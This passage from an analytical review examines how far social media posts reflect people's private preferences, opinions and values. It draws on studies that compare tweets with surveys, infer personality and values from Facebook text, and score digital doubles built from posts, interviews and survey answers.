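A person can have a private preference, in Kuran's sense, without endorsing it. With nobody to impress or fear, the teacher might still watch videos until two in the morning and wish he hadn't.

### Telling an endorsed ideal from a display

If the teacher really endorses reading, he will probably make some effort towards it where his followers can't see. He might read novels that he never posts about, look up ways to cut down on videos, or set a limit on the app and ask his assistant not to lift it after eleven. None of this earns him likes, so he would have little reason to do it if his posts were only for show. If he posted out of fear, he might put his private efforts into something else, as the woman did when she searched about leaving the church.

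Failing to live up to an ideal is much weaker evidence. Frankfurt's unwilling addict relapses and still wants to stop, so watching fourteen hours of videos does not prove that the teacher's enthusiasm for novels is fake. How he feels afterwards is more informative. Regret suggests that watching them was a lapse, while indifference suggests that his reviews are for show. But he could also feel ashamed of falling short of his colleagues' standards, and an assistant might easily mistake that shame for regret.

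The assistant could ask him in private, and ask again a few weeks later to see whether his answer has changed. How it asks could affect what he says. Rasmusen repeats an example from Kuran's book in which 46% of white Americans called Black people irresponsible after a question about affirmative action, but only 23% did when the order was reversed. If the assistant began by telling the teacher that he had watched fourteen hours of videos that week, he might resolve to read more only because he was embarrassed. But it would be hard for him to reflect on his habits without knowing the figure.

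The assistant could also ask the manager whether she would still want to go trekking in Patagonia if she couldn't post any photographs of it. The trip is probably her own ambition if she says yes and has been pricing flights for months without telling anyone. But if she hesitates, and her recent searches are all about kitchen paint, the assistant should probably help her with the painting instead.

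## How far posts and private answers differ in the same person

Asking a user in private helps only if the private answer is closer to the truth than the posts are. Posts should differ a good deal from what the same people say and do in private if they are mostly a performance, and only a little if they show what people are really like. On the third view, some difference is expected between any two settings and doesn't make either one false. Researchers can measure these differences, but the result depends heavily on what they compare the posts with.

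### Choosing a reference measure

Researchers most often use a questionnaire to collect private answers. It can cover things that nobody else can observe, but people may flatter themselves. *Extracting Affect Aggregates from Longitudinal Social Media Data with Temporal Adapters* (2024), a paper on measuring emotions, adds that surveys are prone to recall bias, where people misremember, and reactivity, where being asked can change the answer. Posts are more immediate, but their writers may be performing for an audience, so neither source directly shows what a person felt.

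Friends can correct some of a person's flattering answers. But they may have believed the person's feed, a concern in the study by Back and colleagues, and they see the person only in certain settings. The sales manager's sister and head of department would probably fill in the same form about her differently.

Recorded behaviour, such as purchases or location data, doesn't depend on anyone's memory or wish to impress. It shows what people did but not why. A receipt for three tins of paint wouldn't show whether the manager was looking forward to decorating or would consider it a good use of her leave. Such records are also hard to obtain. Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues note in *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary* that few studies link values to direct records of behaviour. Most ask people to report their own behaviour, which has the same weaknesses as a questionnaire.

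Researchers can also have annotators read the posts and label what they find. This needs no cooperation from the people who wrote the posts, but the labels will have the same omissions and exaggerations as the posts.

If people flatter themselves in a questionnaire, comparing their answers with their feed may not reveal that the feed is idealized. This may have happened in Harris and Bardey's Instagram study. A poor reference measure can also make an accurate feed look inaccurate. If the manager rushes through a questionnaire, for example, her answers may not match her feed.

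### Tweets and survey answers on four issues

*(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph, Shugars and colleagues, 2021) provides the most direct comparison for political opinions. The researchers used a US survey about politics and the pandemic that ran in repeated waves from April 2020, with about 20,000 respondents in each. About 14% of respondents gave a Twitter username. Removing usernames that were clearly wrong, such as those of companies, left 15,160 valid accounts.

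Only 7,943 of these accounts, or 52.4%, had ever posted a tweet. Far fewer had posted about any of the four subjects the researchers chose. The table compares the share that had posted about these subjects with the share of account holders whose survey answers put them in the middle.

| Subject | Accounts with a tweet about it | Neutral in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 22% | 8% |
| Face masks | 12% | 18% |
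| Lockdowns | 18% | 37% |
| Vaccines | 9% | 44% |

An assistant that wanted to know what one of these people thought about vaccines would have found nothing to read in 91% of cases.

The researchers used survey answers to classify each person as for, against or neutral. On vaccines, for example, people counted as for if they had already had the injection or were extremely likely to get it, and against if they were extremely unlikely to. Everyone else counted as neutral, including people who were somewhat likely to get it. On Trump, only people who were unsure about their vote counted as neutral.

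The researchers then selected roughly equal numbers of people with each position and took one relevant tweet from each person for each subject. This gave 1,372 tweets from 1,129 people. Five of the researchers judged each tweeter's position from the tweet and recorded how confident they were. Two read each tweet, and a third settled disagreements.

Readers nearly always recognized people who opposed Trump or supported masks or vaccines. The results on lockdowns are less clear, because the paper reports in one place that readers recognized firm views well and in another that their judgments often disagreed with the survey. On all four subjects, readers identified almost none of the neutral people.

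That failure comes partly from the method. Readers mostly chose "neutral" when a tweet gave no sign of a position, and the comparison left out tweets that either reader was not at all confident about. But an assistant would face the same difficulty, because a tweet that gives no sign of a position isn't evidence that its author is undecided.

Readers also misjudged people with firm views. Leaving neutral people aside, about 30% of those who seemed to support masks or vaccines had given survey answers against them, and about 25% of those who seemed to oppose Trump had said in the survey that they backed him. When readers judged that someone supported Trump, or opposed masks, vaccines or lockdowns, their judgment matched the person's survey answer more than 90% of the time.

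These percentages depend on the sampling. Among the account holders, 66% supported masks and 15% opposed them, but the researchers read roughly equal numbers of tweets from the two groups. If people who tweet about masks are split the same way as the account holders, the error rate would fall from 30% to about 9% for apparent supporters and rise from 10% to about 33% for apparent opponents. An assistant reading ordinary users' tweets would therefore have more reason to doubt a conclusion that someone held the less common view.

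### Why tweets and surveys disagreed

Joseph and colleagues give three causes for the mismatches: timing, differences in what tweets and surveys measure, and errors by respondents and readers.

Most people answered the survey questions about masks in May and June 2020, while most tweets about masks came from July onwards, when the subject had become more partisan. Many of the vaccine tweets were about getting vaccinated, and some of the people who wrote them had apparently been against it when they took the survey. But timing can't fully explain the mismatch between tweets and survey answers, because a person's answers in two waves of the survey matched substantially more often than a tweet and a survey answer the same length of time apart.

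A tweet about a policy may also express something other than support or opposition. Homeschooling came up in 6.4% of the lockdown tweets. Most of these came from exhausted parents, many of whom still supported lockdowns as a health measure. Some people may also have kept unpopular views off Twitter. When tweets and survey answers differed, the tweets consistently looked more liberal, and Twitter's users leaned left at the time. This would fit the performance view, but the researchers could not tell whether people had hidden their views or changed their minds.

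Finally, respondents can answer inaccurately and readers can misread tweets. For 61% of the lockdown tweets, neither reader was very confident. Agreement between readers on those tweets was only 0.40, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Joseph and colleagues decline to call either tweets or surveys the "best" measure. A survey records how people describe their own views when a researcher asks, while a label on a tweet records what someone chose to express and how a stranger understood it. They suspect that Twitter's social norms discourage people from posting before they have made up their minds, which would explain why the undecided were so hard to find. An assistant would usually have more than one tweet per subject, so it might misread fewer people with firm views, but it would still learn little about people who stayed silent until they were sure.

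In *Silence and Noise* (2026), a survey about self-censorship, participants on average agreed that the opinions they express on social media differ from their private ones and that they feel inclined to conform. Only 29% said they amplify their true opinions. If these answers are accurate, an assistant that toned down every strong opinion in a feed would be wrong about most people.

### Correcting Facebook posts for self-presentation

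If self-presentation left recognizable signs in people's language, an assistant could adjust for it without asking them anything. Hall and Caton (2017), in *Am I who I say I am?*, looked for such signs. They paid 509 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to fill in questionnaires about their personality, well-being and use of Facebook, and to let a Facebook app collect only the status updates from their timelines. About half of the participants were in India and half in the United States. The language analysis covers the 283 timelines that were mainly in English and had at least 50 words.

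Software counted how often each person used words from categories such as positive emotion or family. On average, 6.16% of the words in a timeline expressed positive emotion and 2.06% expressed negative emotion. Hall and Caton interpret this as self-presentation, noting that the software's dictionary contains more negative words than positive ones. But they also say the figures are in line with established standards for the software. A balance that is normal for other kinds of writing doesn't show that Facebook users were hiding their bad days. A diary or private messages from the same people would have made a better comparison.

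A Facebook study that Hall and Caton cite gives better evidence that people hold things back. It tracked what 3.9 million users typed before they posted, and found that 71% censored themselves in some way, by changing or abandoning something they had typed. It doesn't show whether the missing words would have changed anyone's impression of the users.

To correct for self-presentation, Hall and Caton propose weighting word categories to predict people's answers to personality questionnaires, then applying those weights to a new timeline and treating the result as closer to the person's real personality. This method can only bring the estimate closer to what people say about themselves. If the manager and people like her flatter themselves on questionnaires, a model trained on their answers would reproduce the flattery.

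The published accuracy also doesn't show how well the correction works from posts. The paper's abstract gives an average of 74.6%, while its results give 68.8%. Only 80 of the models' 136 predictors were measures of language, and the rest came from the survey. Self-esteem and resilience, both measured by questionnaire, were among the strongest predictors of several traits. Someone who describes herself as resilient will probably also describe herself as calm, whatever she posts on Facebook.

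The paper lists the word categories associated with each trait in its language-only models, but doesn't report how accurate those models were. Some of the associations are hard to explain. For example, semicolons were associated with lower openness and higher extraversion. With 80 categories and fewer than 300 people, several such associations would probably appear by chance, so the study offers little support for correcting an individual's posts in this way.

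### Values in essays and in status updates

The Personal Values Dictionary provides a more direct test of whether people write about the values they say they hold. It contains 1,068 words, each assigned to one of Schwartz's ten values. Ponizovskiy and colleagues started with lists of possible words, had experts sort them by value, and kept those that tended to appear together in real texts. A person's score for a value is the rate at which they use its words, adjusted for how much they use value words in general. Both favourable and unfavourable references count, so "safe" and "dangerous" both raise the score for security.

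The researchers used the dictionary to score the private essays and Facebook updates that Boyd and colleagues had studied, and compared the scores with the writers' answers to the Schwartz Value Survey. The table shows the correlation between the dictionary and survey scores for each value.

| Value | Essays | Facebook updates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Stimulation | 0.12 | 0.11 |
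| Hedonism | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Achievement | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Power | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| Security | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Conformity | 0.07 | −0.05 |
| Tradition | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Benevolence | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Universalism | 0.29 | 0.14 |

Seven of the ten correlations were statistically significant in the essays and six on Facebook, where all of them were small. This doesn't show that an audience made people less truthful, because the essay writers had been asked what mattered to them, and people seldom address that question in a status update. Power, security and conformity could not be measured in either kind of text, so a public audience can't be the only reason for failing to measure them.

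The dictionary's scores are also noisy. Bloggers' scores in one year correlated with their scores the next year at only 0.32 on average. If the Facebook scores were equally unreliable, their correlation with even a perfect questionnaire could not exceed about 0.57. Correcting for this would raise the significant Facebook correlations from 0.10–0.16 to about 0.18–0.28, which is still weak. Earlier studies that combined many word categories to predict people's values did somewhat better. One study of 799 Reddit users, which Ponizovskiy and colleagues cite, explained 14% to 18% of the variation in questionnaire scores.

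Some value words correlated more strongly with a different value than with their own. On Facebook, the use of benevolence words correlated more with how highly people rated conformity (0.15) and tradition (0.17) than with how highly they rated benevolence (0.07). Words about power correlated with self-direction but not with power. Ponizovskiy and colleagues speculate, plausibly, that social approval is responsible. Kind words are welcome in public, so people who use them may want to fit in, while people who write openly about power may be showing independence. The dictionary could also produce this result by itself, because someone who complains about a controlling boss also uses words about power.

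An assistant that has to choose between a person's values needs to know how that person ranks them. The researchers correlated each person's ten dictionary scores with the same person's ten survey scores. The average correlation was 0.41 for the essays and 0.33 for Facebook. Much of that agreement arose because most people rank benevolence high and power low, so an assistant that gave everyone the same typical ranking would often seem to know them. When the researchers removed the average profile, the correlations fell to 0.20 for the essays and 0.10 for Facebook.

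For comparison, Ponizovskiy and colleagues cite a study in which people close to a participant rated that participant's values. After the same adjustment, those ratings correlated with the participant's own at 0.66. Both groups answered questionnaires, which makes agreement easier, but the gap between 0.66 and 0.10 is still very large. An assistant could probably learn far more about what matters to the manager from her sister than from word counts of her posts. A language model that understood the posts might do better than the dictionary, but it would still have to rely on what she had posted.

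### Interest labels taken from the posts

Interests such as hiking or coffee are easier to recognize in a feed than values are, and easier for an assistant to act on. *SocialPersona* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can infer these interests from the timelines of 171 people, with up to 200 posts from each over two years. It compares the models' inferences with a reference list of 2,597 interest tags in seven areas: sport and the outdoors, entertainment, gaming, food and drink, travel and city exploration, photography and other creative work, and pets.

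A language model first suggested tags for individual posts. Software merged the suggestions for each person, and a stronger model checked the results. Five trained annotators then compared every profile with the posts it was based on. They changed about 12% of the suggested tags, mostly by removing those with too little evidence. The account holders did not check the tags.

This makes the list a good record of what the posts support, but it can't reveal curation. A model's total error about a person has two parts:

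model's picture − person = (model's picture − what the posts support) + (what the posts support − person)

The test measures only how closely the model's description of a person matches what their posts support. Curation can make the posts differ from the person, but the size of that difference doesn't affect the model's score. A model that gave the manager the tags "beach holidays" and "marathon running" would get full marks. If it added a tag saying she would rather be painting her kitchen, the tag would be true but would count as a mistake because her posts don't support it.

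The researchers call these interests revealed preferences, but people reveal them by posting in front of an audience. A purchase or private search would be better evidence of a preference the person had no reason to display.

Zhang and colleagues also set out to avoid celebrities, brands and "highly curated public profiles". From 8,000 candidate accounts, they kept those with between 5 and 5,000 followers and a fairly even ratio of followers to accounts followed, then removed commercial and celebrity-like accounts by hand. This is a sensible way to find ordinary users, but it leaves out many of the people whose feeds would be most misleading. It also can't detect curation by people with ordinary accounts, so the manager, with a few hundred followers, might easily have passed.

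The researchers tested six models on 100 of the timelines, using written descriptions of the photographs. The models were fairly good at telling which of the seven areas a person was interested in, but much worse at naming the interests. GPT-5.4 did best. It summarized the timeline in blocks of 20 posts and then combined the summaries. About 51% of its tags matched the reference list, and it found about 35% of the tags on the list. The usual way to combine these two figures is an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect result:

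F1 = 2 × 0.51 × 0.35 / (0.51 + 0.35) = 0.41

The models had replaced most of the missing tags with broader ones. When models read a whole timeline at once, they gave an average of 1.5 tags for each area where a person was active, while the reference list had 3.4. For one person, GPT-5.4 reduced seven food interests, including coffee and birthday cake, to "sweets and desserts" and "restaurants and dining out". Another model inferred that the same person liked baking, though the posts showed only bought cakes and restaurant meals.

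The instructions may have encouraged this by telling models to prefer fewer, broader tags and to expect only one or two reliable ones in most areas. Zhang and colleagues tested this by removing these limits for one model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The share of reference tags it found rose only from 16% to 18%, while the share of its own tags that were correct fell from 49% to 42%. They conclude that the limits were not the main problem. That is convincing for this model, but Qwen wasn't the strongest of the six models, and GPT-5.4 might have responded differently.

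All of these errors occurred even though the posts contained the evidence, so more candid posts would not fix them. An assistant could still recommend a generic restaurant to a coffee lover whose feed was completely honest.

### Privacy attitudes and what people say they share

Private answers can be misleading too, because people's general statements about themselves may not match what they do. In the best-known example, many people say they worry about sharing personal information but share it anyway, which researchers call the privacy paradox.

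*PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested whether language models could predict people's decisions about sharing data. It used 9,400 answers to questions about sharing data from 1,000 people in five published studies of AI and chatbots. One participant agreed that online companies' requests for personal information are usually bothersome, but also reported often sharing identifiers, such as a name or phone number, with a chatbot.

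The researchers gave nine models different combinations of a person's demographics, experience with AI, and general attitudes to privacy. The best score across all five studies was 40.4%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro when it was given the person's experience and attitudes. That was only about four percentage points higher than the 36.3% it scored with no information about the person. The scoring was strict, since on most questions an answer one step away on a four- or five-point scale counted as wrong.

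Flemings and Annavaram report that attitudes alone were often less useful than experience alone, which they attribute to the privacy paradox. But the differences were small. Gemini 3 Flash scored 38.6% with attitudes and 39.3% with experience, while Gemma 4 31B did slightly better with attitudes. The models may also have been poor at using the attitudes they were given. Comparing people's attitudes directly with their answers would test the paradox better than measuring a model's accuracy.

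The "behaviour" in this benchmark also consists of questionnaire answers. Some participants estimated how often they shared certain information, and others responded to hypothetical situations or rated statements. Nobody checked their chat logs. The results show that general attitudes predict more specific answers poorly, but they don't show how far either differs from what people actually do. The benchmark included no public posts, so it can't show whether a feed would have been a better or worse guide.

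An assistant should ask specific questions, because it would learn more from asking "May I give this hotel your phone number?" than "Do you care about privacy?"

### Interests, opinions and values

How reliable posts are as evidence depends on what the assistant is inferring from them. For interests, the size of the gap between what people post and what they like is still unknown, because SocialPersona has no independent measure of what people like. A long series of hiking photographs is good evidence that someone hikes, but much weaker evidence that they would choose hiking over something they never photograph. To measure the gap, researchers would have to ask account holders to correct their tags and add missing ones, ideally alongside records of how they spent their time.

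In these comparisons, posts are most accurate about firm opinions. When someone has clearly taken a side in public, an assistant can usually believe them, especially if the post is recent and the opinion is unpopular among their followers. The main exceptions are people who have since changed their minds and people who go along with their audience.

Moderate opinions are much harder to find, because people with mixed feelings may post nothing until they have decided. Goffman's performers hid what didn't fit the part, but an undecided person may have nothing they want to announce. In both cases the assistant finds no posts on the subject, and it should treat that as missing information. Guessing a position from the person's other posts would be risky.

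The evidence is weakest for values. Word counts from Facebook reveal very little about how a person's priorities differ from everyone else's, and nothing about how much that person values security, which may be what the manager most wants from a month at home. It isn't clear how much of this weakness comes from self-presentation and how much from a crude dictionary or the subjects people post about. Until researchers can separate these causes, an assistant that needs to weigh security against stimulation should ask the manager.

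## Whether digital doubles fail because of the posts or because of the model

A digital double of the sales manager might answer that she would spend a month off trekking in Patagonia. Her posts could have misled it, or the model could give that answer for almost anyone. To find out which, researchers can remove the posts and see whether the answers get worse. They can also build doubles from interviews and surveys, which aren't meant for followers.

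### How researchers build and score a double

To build a double, a researcher puts a person's posts, interview transcript or survey answers into a language model's prompt. The researcher then tests the double on questions that the person has answered separately, and compares the two sets of answers.

The simplest score is the average error, which is how far the double's answers are from the person's on average. It can be low even when the model has learned nothing about any individual. Suppose four people have the openness scores below, on a scale from 1 to 5, and a researcher builds two kinds of double for them.

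| Person | Own score | Double A | Double B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Ben | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Cara | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Dev | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Average error | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Double A and Double B have the same average error, even though Double A gives the same default answer for everyone and Double B puts all four people in the right order. Double B is always half a point too low, so a researcher who noticed this could correct it completely. The average also doesn't show that Double A misses the score of Ana, the least typical of the four, by a full point.

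A high correlation across people is harder to get by luck. For a single question, it measures whether the double gives higher answers for the people who gave higher answers. Double B would have a perfect correlation and Double A none. But some researchers calculate the correlation across questions for each person, and default answers can inflate that. Almost everyone agrees more strongly that honesty matters than that they enjoy arguing, so a double that gave everybody the average answer to each question would still correlate well with most people's answers.

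*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reviewed 52 studies that used language models in place of human respondents. Only six compared the predictions with each participant's own answers to several questions, and none of the six checked whether the average human answer would have done better. Ahn and colleagues ran this check on four public datasets, and the average answer beat the language model on all four, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. This is a demanding comparison, because an assistant facing a new question would not have other people's answers to it. But it shows that a double can score well without capturing much about the individual.

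### Doubles built from Facebook posts

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) applied similar checks to doubles built from posts. The study covered 125 users of the myPersonality Facebook app who had each written at least 25 posts, typically about 870 words in total. Four language models read each person's posts and answered a 60-item Big Five questionnaire as that person, either one item at a time or all at once. The researchers then repeated the runs without the posts to see how the models answered by default.

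The posts seem to have helped GPT-4 a little when it answered one item at a time, as its average error for openness was 0.50 with them and 0.58 without them. But two much smaller models, Gemma and Llama, had an error of only 0.47 with no text. When Gemma answered all the items at once, its error for neuroticism was slightly lower without the posts (0.63) than with them (0.65).

GPT-4's average error of 0.50 was also lower than the 0.68 that the researchers got by drawing scores at random from a large population survey. That baseline is easy to beat because random guesses add errors of their own. Openness scores in this group had a standard deviation of 0.62. If they followed a normal distribution, guessing the group's average for every user would give an average error of about 0.8 × 0.62, or 0.5, the same as GPT-4's error after reading the posts.

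GPT-4's error varied widely between users, from about 0.2 for the most open quarter to 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the least open quarter. The median user scored 4.25 out of 5 for openness, so a model that tended to describe people as open would do well on most of this group, whatever they had posted. But it would give a user who preferred familiar routines a double that liked novelty. If the manager is such a person, this error could be enough to make her double send her to Patagonia.

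For some models and traits, the posts made much more difference. When Llama answered all the items at once, adding the posts cut its error for agreeableness from 1.33 to 0.68. But in the runs without posts, the models were instructed to answer about themselves, not about a typical person. The posts may have helped Llama mainly by getting it to answer like an ordinary Facebook user. Scoring each person against a double built from someone else's posts would show how much of the improvement depended on the person's own posts.

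Di Cursi and colleagues also removed any effect of curation by giving each model the person's true Big Five scores instead of their posts and asking it to answer the questionnaire accordingly. GPT-4 did this well for extraversion and neuroticism, even for people with very high or low scores, but less consistently for the other three traits. For people with unusual profiles, the smaller models often gave answers that were too close to average. Part of the failure therefore comes from how the models turn a description of a person into that person's answers, which better posts would not fix.

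Bailey and colleagues reported that statistical models could predict traits from this app's status updates with an average correlation of 0.41. Di Cursi and colleagues did not report correlations, so GPT-4 may have done as well. Even if it had, its average error would be only slightly lower than that of guessing the average. If a model's guesses have a correlation of r with the truth and are scaled to minimize error, its typical error is √(1 − r²) times the error of guessing the average. For r = 0.41 this is 0.91, so an error of 0.50 would fall only to about 0.45.

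Giving the models more text didn't reliably help either. When the researchers fed GPT-4 progressively longer portions of the six longest sets of posts, its error fell in some cases, rose in others and often hardly changed.

All four models are old. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the other three have only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Newer models may read posts better, although in the SocialPersona test GPT-5.4 found only about a third of the interests the posts supported. Most of the recent research on doubles has used evidence other than posts.

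### Doubles built from interviews

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the most encouraging results. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and their views on society. A language model then received a person's whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, and answered questions as that person. The participants answered the same questions themselves, and again two weeks later.

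The second round matters because people don't always give the same answer twice, and no double can be expected to predict someone's answers better than that person's own earlier answers do. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, the doubles matched participants' answers 68.85% of the time, while participants repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.85, the figure most accounts of the study quote.

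| Task | Double and person | Person two weeks apart | Scaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey (same answer) | 68.85% | 81.25% | 0.85 |
| Big Five traits (correlation) | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Economic games (correlation) | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.66 |

Much of the 0.85 score came from what the model could guess without an interview. Doubles that knew only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, so the interview added 0.14. Because the scores are not the share of answers the doubles got right, this gain is equivalent to about 11 more correct answers in every hundred, rather than 14.

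Participants in the economic games divided or invested real money. The interview doubles' errors there were not smaller, by a statistically significant margin, than those of doubles that knew only demographics. This is a discouraging result for an assistant that has to predict what people will choose when they have something to lose.

The correlations in the table are also less impressive than they look. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) points out that Park and colleagues calculated theirs across questions for each participant. Most people score higher for agreeableness than for neuroticism, so a double with a typical profile would do fairly well. Even the doubles that knew only demographics had a scaled correlation of 0.55 on the Big Five.

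Park and colleagues also built doubles from a short paragraph each participant wrote about themselves, similar to a long social media bio. These doubles scored 0.70 on the General Social Survey, no better than doubles built from demographics, but 0.75 on the Big Five. A brief self-description seems to convey someone's personality quite well but hardly anything about their opinions, even when they write it for researchers.

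The interviews' advantage doesn't seem to depend on their length. The doubles still scored 0.79 on the survey with 80% of the transcript removed at random, which would leave about 1,300 words for the average participant, not much more than the Facebook users had written. But the interviewer had asked about subjects that overlap with the survey's, such as race and policing, while the Facebook users wrote about whatever they liked. The interviews may have worked better because of this overlap, because nobody was performing for followers, or both.

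*Identity from the Outside* (2026) calls this study the strongest evidence so far that a double can resemble a particular person, but notes that it measures only one narrow kind of resemblance, in recorded answers to questionnaires and tasks. Interviews about a more specific subject have produced less accurate doubles. In *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, Wang and Siu (2026) interviewed office workers about how they worked, then compared the workers' opinions of new AI products with those of their doubles. The doubles' answers were realistic as a group but failed to reproduce those of the particular people behind them.

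### Doubles built from 500 survey answers

Peng and colleagues gave their doubles even more private evidence. Each participant had spent nearly two and a half hours answering over 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. The researchers then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of these people and their doubles, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation. They measured 164 outcomes and compared the full doubles with ones that had less information.

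| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 survey answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale, so a perfect double would score 1. Over 500 answers raised it by only 0.014 compared with knowing nothing about the person. They helped more with the correlation, but 0.197 is still low. If answers follow a normal distribution, a double with that correlation would correctly pick out which of two people gave the higher answer about 56% of the time. (The model that knew nothing scored above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

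No follower saw these survey answers, so public curation can't explain the result. The doubles still gave less varied answers than the people they imitated on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They also relied on stereotypes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the full doubles' answers differed by an average of 0.132 from the demographic doubles' answers and by 0.252 from the real people's. That comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because people's answers include random variation that no double could match. But if the model had learned much about individuals from the extra answers, its accuracy should have improved more than it did.

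The doubles could also present people more favourably than they presented themselves. They were less accurate on questions where one answer was more socially acceptable, and seemed to favour that answer more than the participants did. They also reported less use of Netflix and TikTok than the participants did. When a double built from a feed is too flattering, the cause may therefore be the model rather than the posts. The model might make the teacher who posts about novels sound more bookish than he is, even if it had never seen his posts.

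### What the models miss

Ahn and colleagues tested whether the missing information existed, using a related dataset in which the same people had answered some questions twice. They first subtracted the average answer to each question, leaving only how each person differed from the average. About 61% of the variation in these differences was stable from one occasion to the next, and the rest was noise. The language model's predictions explained about 5% of the variation, so most of what it missed was lasting differences between people.

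Nearly all of the stable part was specific to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do and coriander less. Very little came from some people giving higher answers in general. A person's earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of the question-specific part, while the language model recovered about 10%.

The language model also failed to use information it had. Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a simple statistical model, to the same survey records. It explained 9% of the differences between people in the data from Peng and colleagues and 15% in the related dataset, compared with 4% and 5% for the language model. The regression had an unfair advantage because it could learn from other people's answers to each question, but its success still shows that the records contained useful information that the language model didn't use. Further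 training on people's answers made the language model's predictions less accurate about individuals in both datasets, though in one it made them nearly as varied as human answers.

This is a reason to be careful about what counts as an improvement, because a double that varies more isn't necessarily better. Let s be the spread of the double's answers to a question divided by the spread of people's answers, and r the correlation between the two. If the double gets the average right, its mean squared error, divided by that of giving everyone the average answer, is

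1 + s² − 2rs

Digital doubles predict people's answers better than the average answer does only if their spread, as a fraction of the human spread, is less than twice their correlation with the real answers. At a correlation of 0.2, that limit is 40%, but the typical figure in the data from Peng and colleagues was 63%. This makes the doubles' squared error about 14% larger than if they had given the average answer for everyone. Their answers varied less than people's did, but still too much for how little the doubles had learned. An assistant with weak evidence about a user would often do better to stay close to what most people want.

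Newer models have not solved the problem. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and neither beat the older GPT-4.1. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, found that doubles could reproduce an experiment's average result while revealing little about which participants differed from it. Newer models and richer information improved some measures but didn't reliably reduce the number of people a study would need. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, found a similar gap in simulated survey respondents based only on demographic descriptions. Even with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the nearest simulated respondents were further from real people's combinations of answers than people in another human sample would have been.

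Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, got much better results with doubles of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed households for decades and asks each person hundreds of questions. Their best accuracy on 183 held-back questions was 0.788, only slightly higher than in the study by Peng and colleagues, but their best correlation was 0.590, about three times as high.

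The most likely explanation is that the held-back questions came from the same survey as the answers the models had seen, so many of them probably resembled questions in the prompt. Peng and colleagues, by contrast, tested their doubles on new studies. Ahn and colleagues found a similar contrast within one dataset, where the language model did far better on questions about policies people supported than on the rest. They could not tell whether the model lacked the relevant information for the other questions or failed to use it.

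If a double's predictions depend on closely related evidence, even an honest feed might help it predict which beach the manager would choose, but not whether she would rather stay at home.

### Personality from conversations with a chatbot

An earlier experiment kept the model the same and changed only how it collected evidence. Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, randomly assigned 566 people to talk to one of three versions of a GPT-4 chatbot. Each person sent 15 messages and then filled in a Big Five questionnaire. GPT-4 estimated the person's scores from the conversation.

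One version of the chatbot was told to work out the user's personality without revealing this. Its conversations gave an average correlation of 0.443 with the questionnaire. Another version tried to get to know the user in a natural conversation, which gave 0.218. The last simply acted as a helpful assistant, which gave 0.117. Users found conversations with the first version as natural and pleasant as those with the second.

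By this measure, the same model did nearly four times as well when it had asked the right questions. None of the conversations was public, so the difference had nothing to do with followers. The ordinary assistant did poorly because people who ask for help with a spreadsheet don't say much about themselves, so an assistant that relied on such chats might learn very little about them.

Participants answered the questionnaire straight after the conversation, so those who had described themselves to a chatbot may have given answers consistent with what they had told it, which could have inflated the highest figure. The study also measured traits rather than values, and used a model that is now several generations old.

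### Sounding like someone

In *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics*, Davoudi, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can write as a particular person would. They gave four models 50 of a person's tweets and asked for new ones. Twelve people then rated tweets that the models had written in their names, knowing that an AI had written them. For each model, the participants said they definitely or probably would have written between 39 and 44 of the 60 tweets.

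That is an impressive result from so little material, but the group was small and not typical. Of the nineteen people who completed the study, the researchers excluded seven who failed to recognize their own genuine tweets, mixed in as an attention check. This removed careless participants, but it may also have removed people reluctant to call any tweet typical of them, and so raised the models' scores.

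How well the models recognized a person's writing also depended partly on its topic. GPT-4's F1 score was about 0.94 when it had to separate someone's tweets from those of randomly chosen users, but about 0.80 when the other tweets were on similar topics.

In *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) set a harder test, asking models to predict a person's actual reply to a post. The models received up to 29 of the person's earlier replies, a short biography that another model had inferred from them, both, or neither. A small Llama model with no extra training did much better when it saw the earlier replies, partly because they showed it how short a reply should be.

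The researchers then trained the model on thousands of other users' replies. After this, its predicted replies were nearly as close to the real ones without any information about the person as with the person's biography and earlier replies. On a measure of difference in meaning, where lower is better, it scored 0.418 without this information and 0.397 with it. Most of what made a reply realistic was general to the platform and the post rather than particular to the person.

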